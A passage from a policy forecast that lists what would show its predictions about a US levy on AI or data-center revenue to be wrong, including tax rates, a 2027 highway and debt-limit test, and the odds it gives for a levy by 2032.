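The clearest evidence against the forecast would be a law that based a levy's rate on an estimate of catastrophic risk and changed the rate when the estimate changed. One such law in any large economy would show that legislators can treat AI differently from carbon. A law that charged 3 percent of revenue and mentioned catastrophe only in its preamble would not show this.

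The forecast would also be wrong if Congress enacted a levy above 10 percent of AI sales by the end of 2032 and mass unemployment or a major AI disaster had not come first. A rate that high after either event would confirm that the sales method works only in ordinary times. A federal levy below half a percent of sales, after subtracting special exemptions, would show that the forecast was too high.

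The first useful test will probably come in 2027, when Congress has to find money for highways and raise the federal debt limit. If Democrats leave data centers out of both bills despite their majorities and the election results, the one-in-two chance of a levy by 2032 is too high. If Trump signs a tax on data-center revenue, the one-in-six chance of a levy before he leaves office was probably too low, and the rate in that law will be better evidence of the rate an AI levy would be given than the rate of any tax on carbon, beer or cigarettes.
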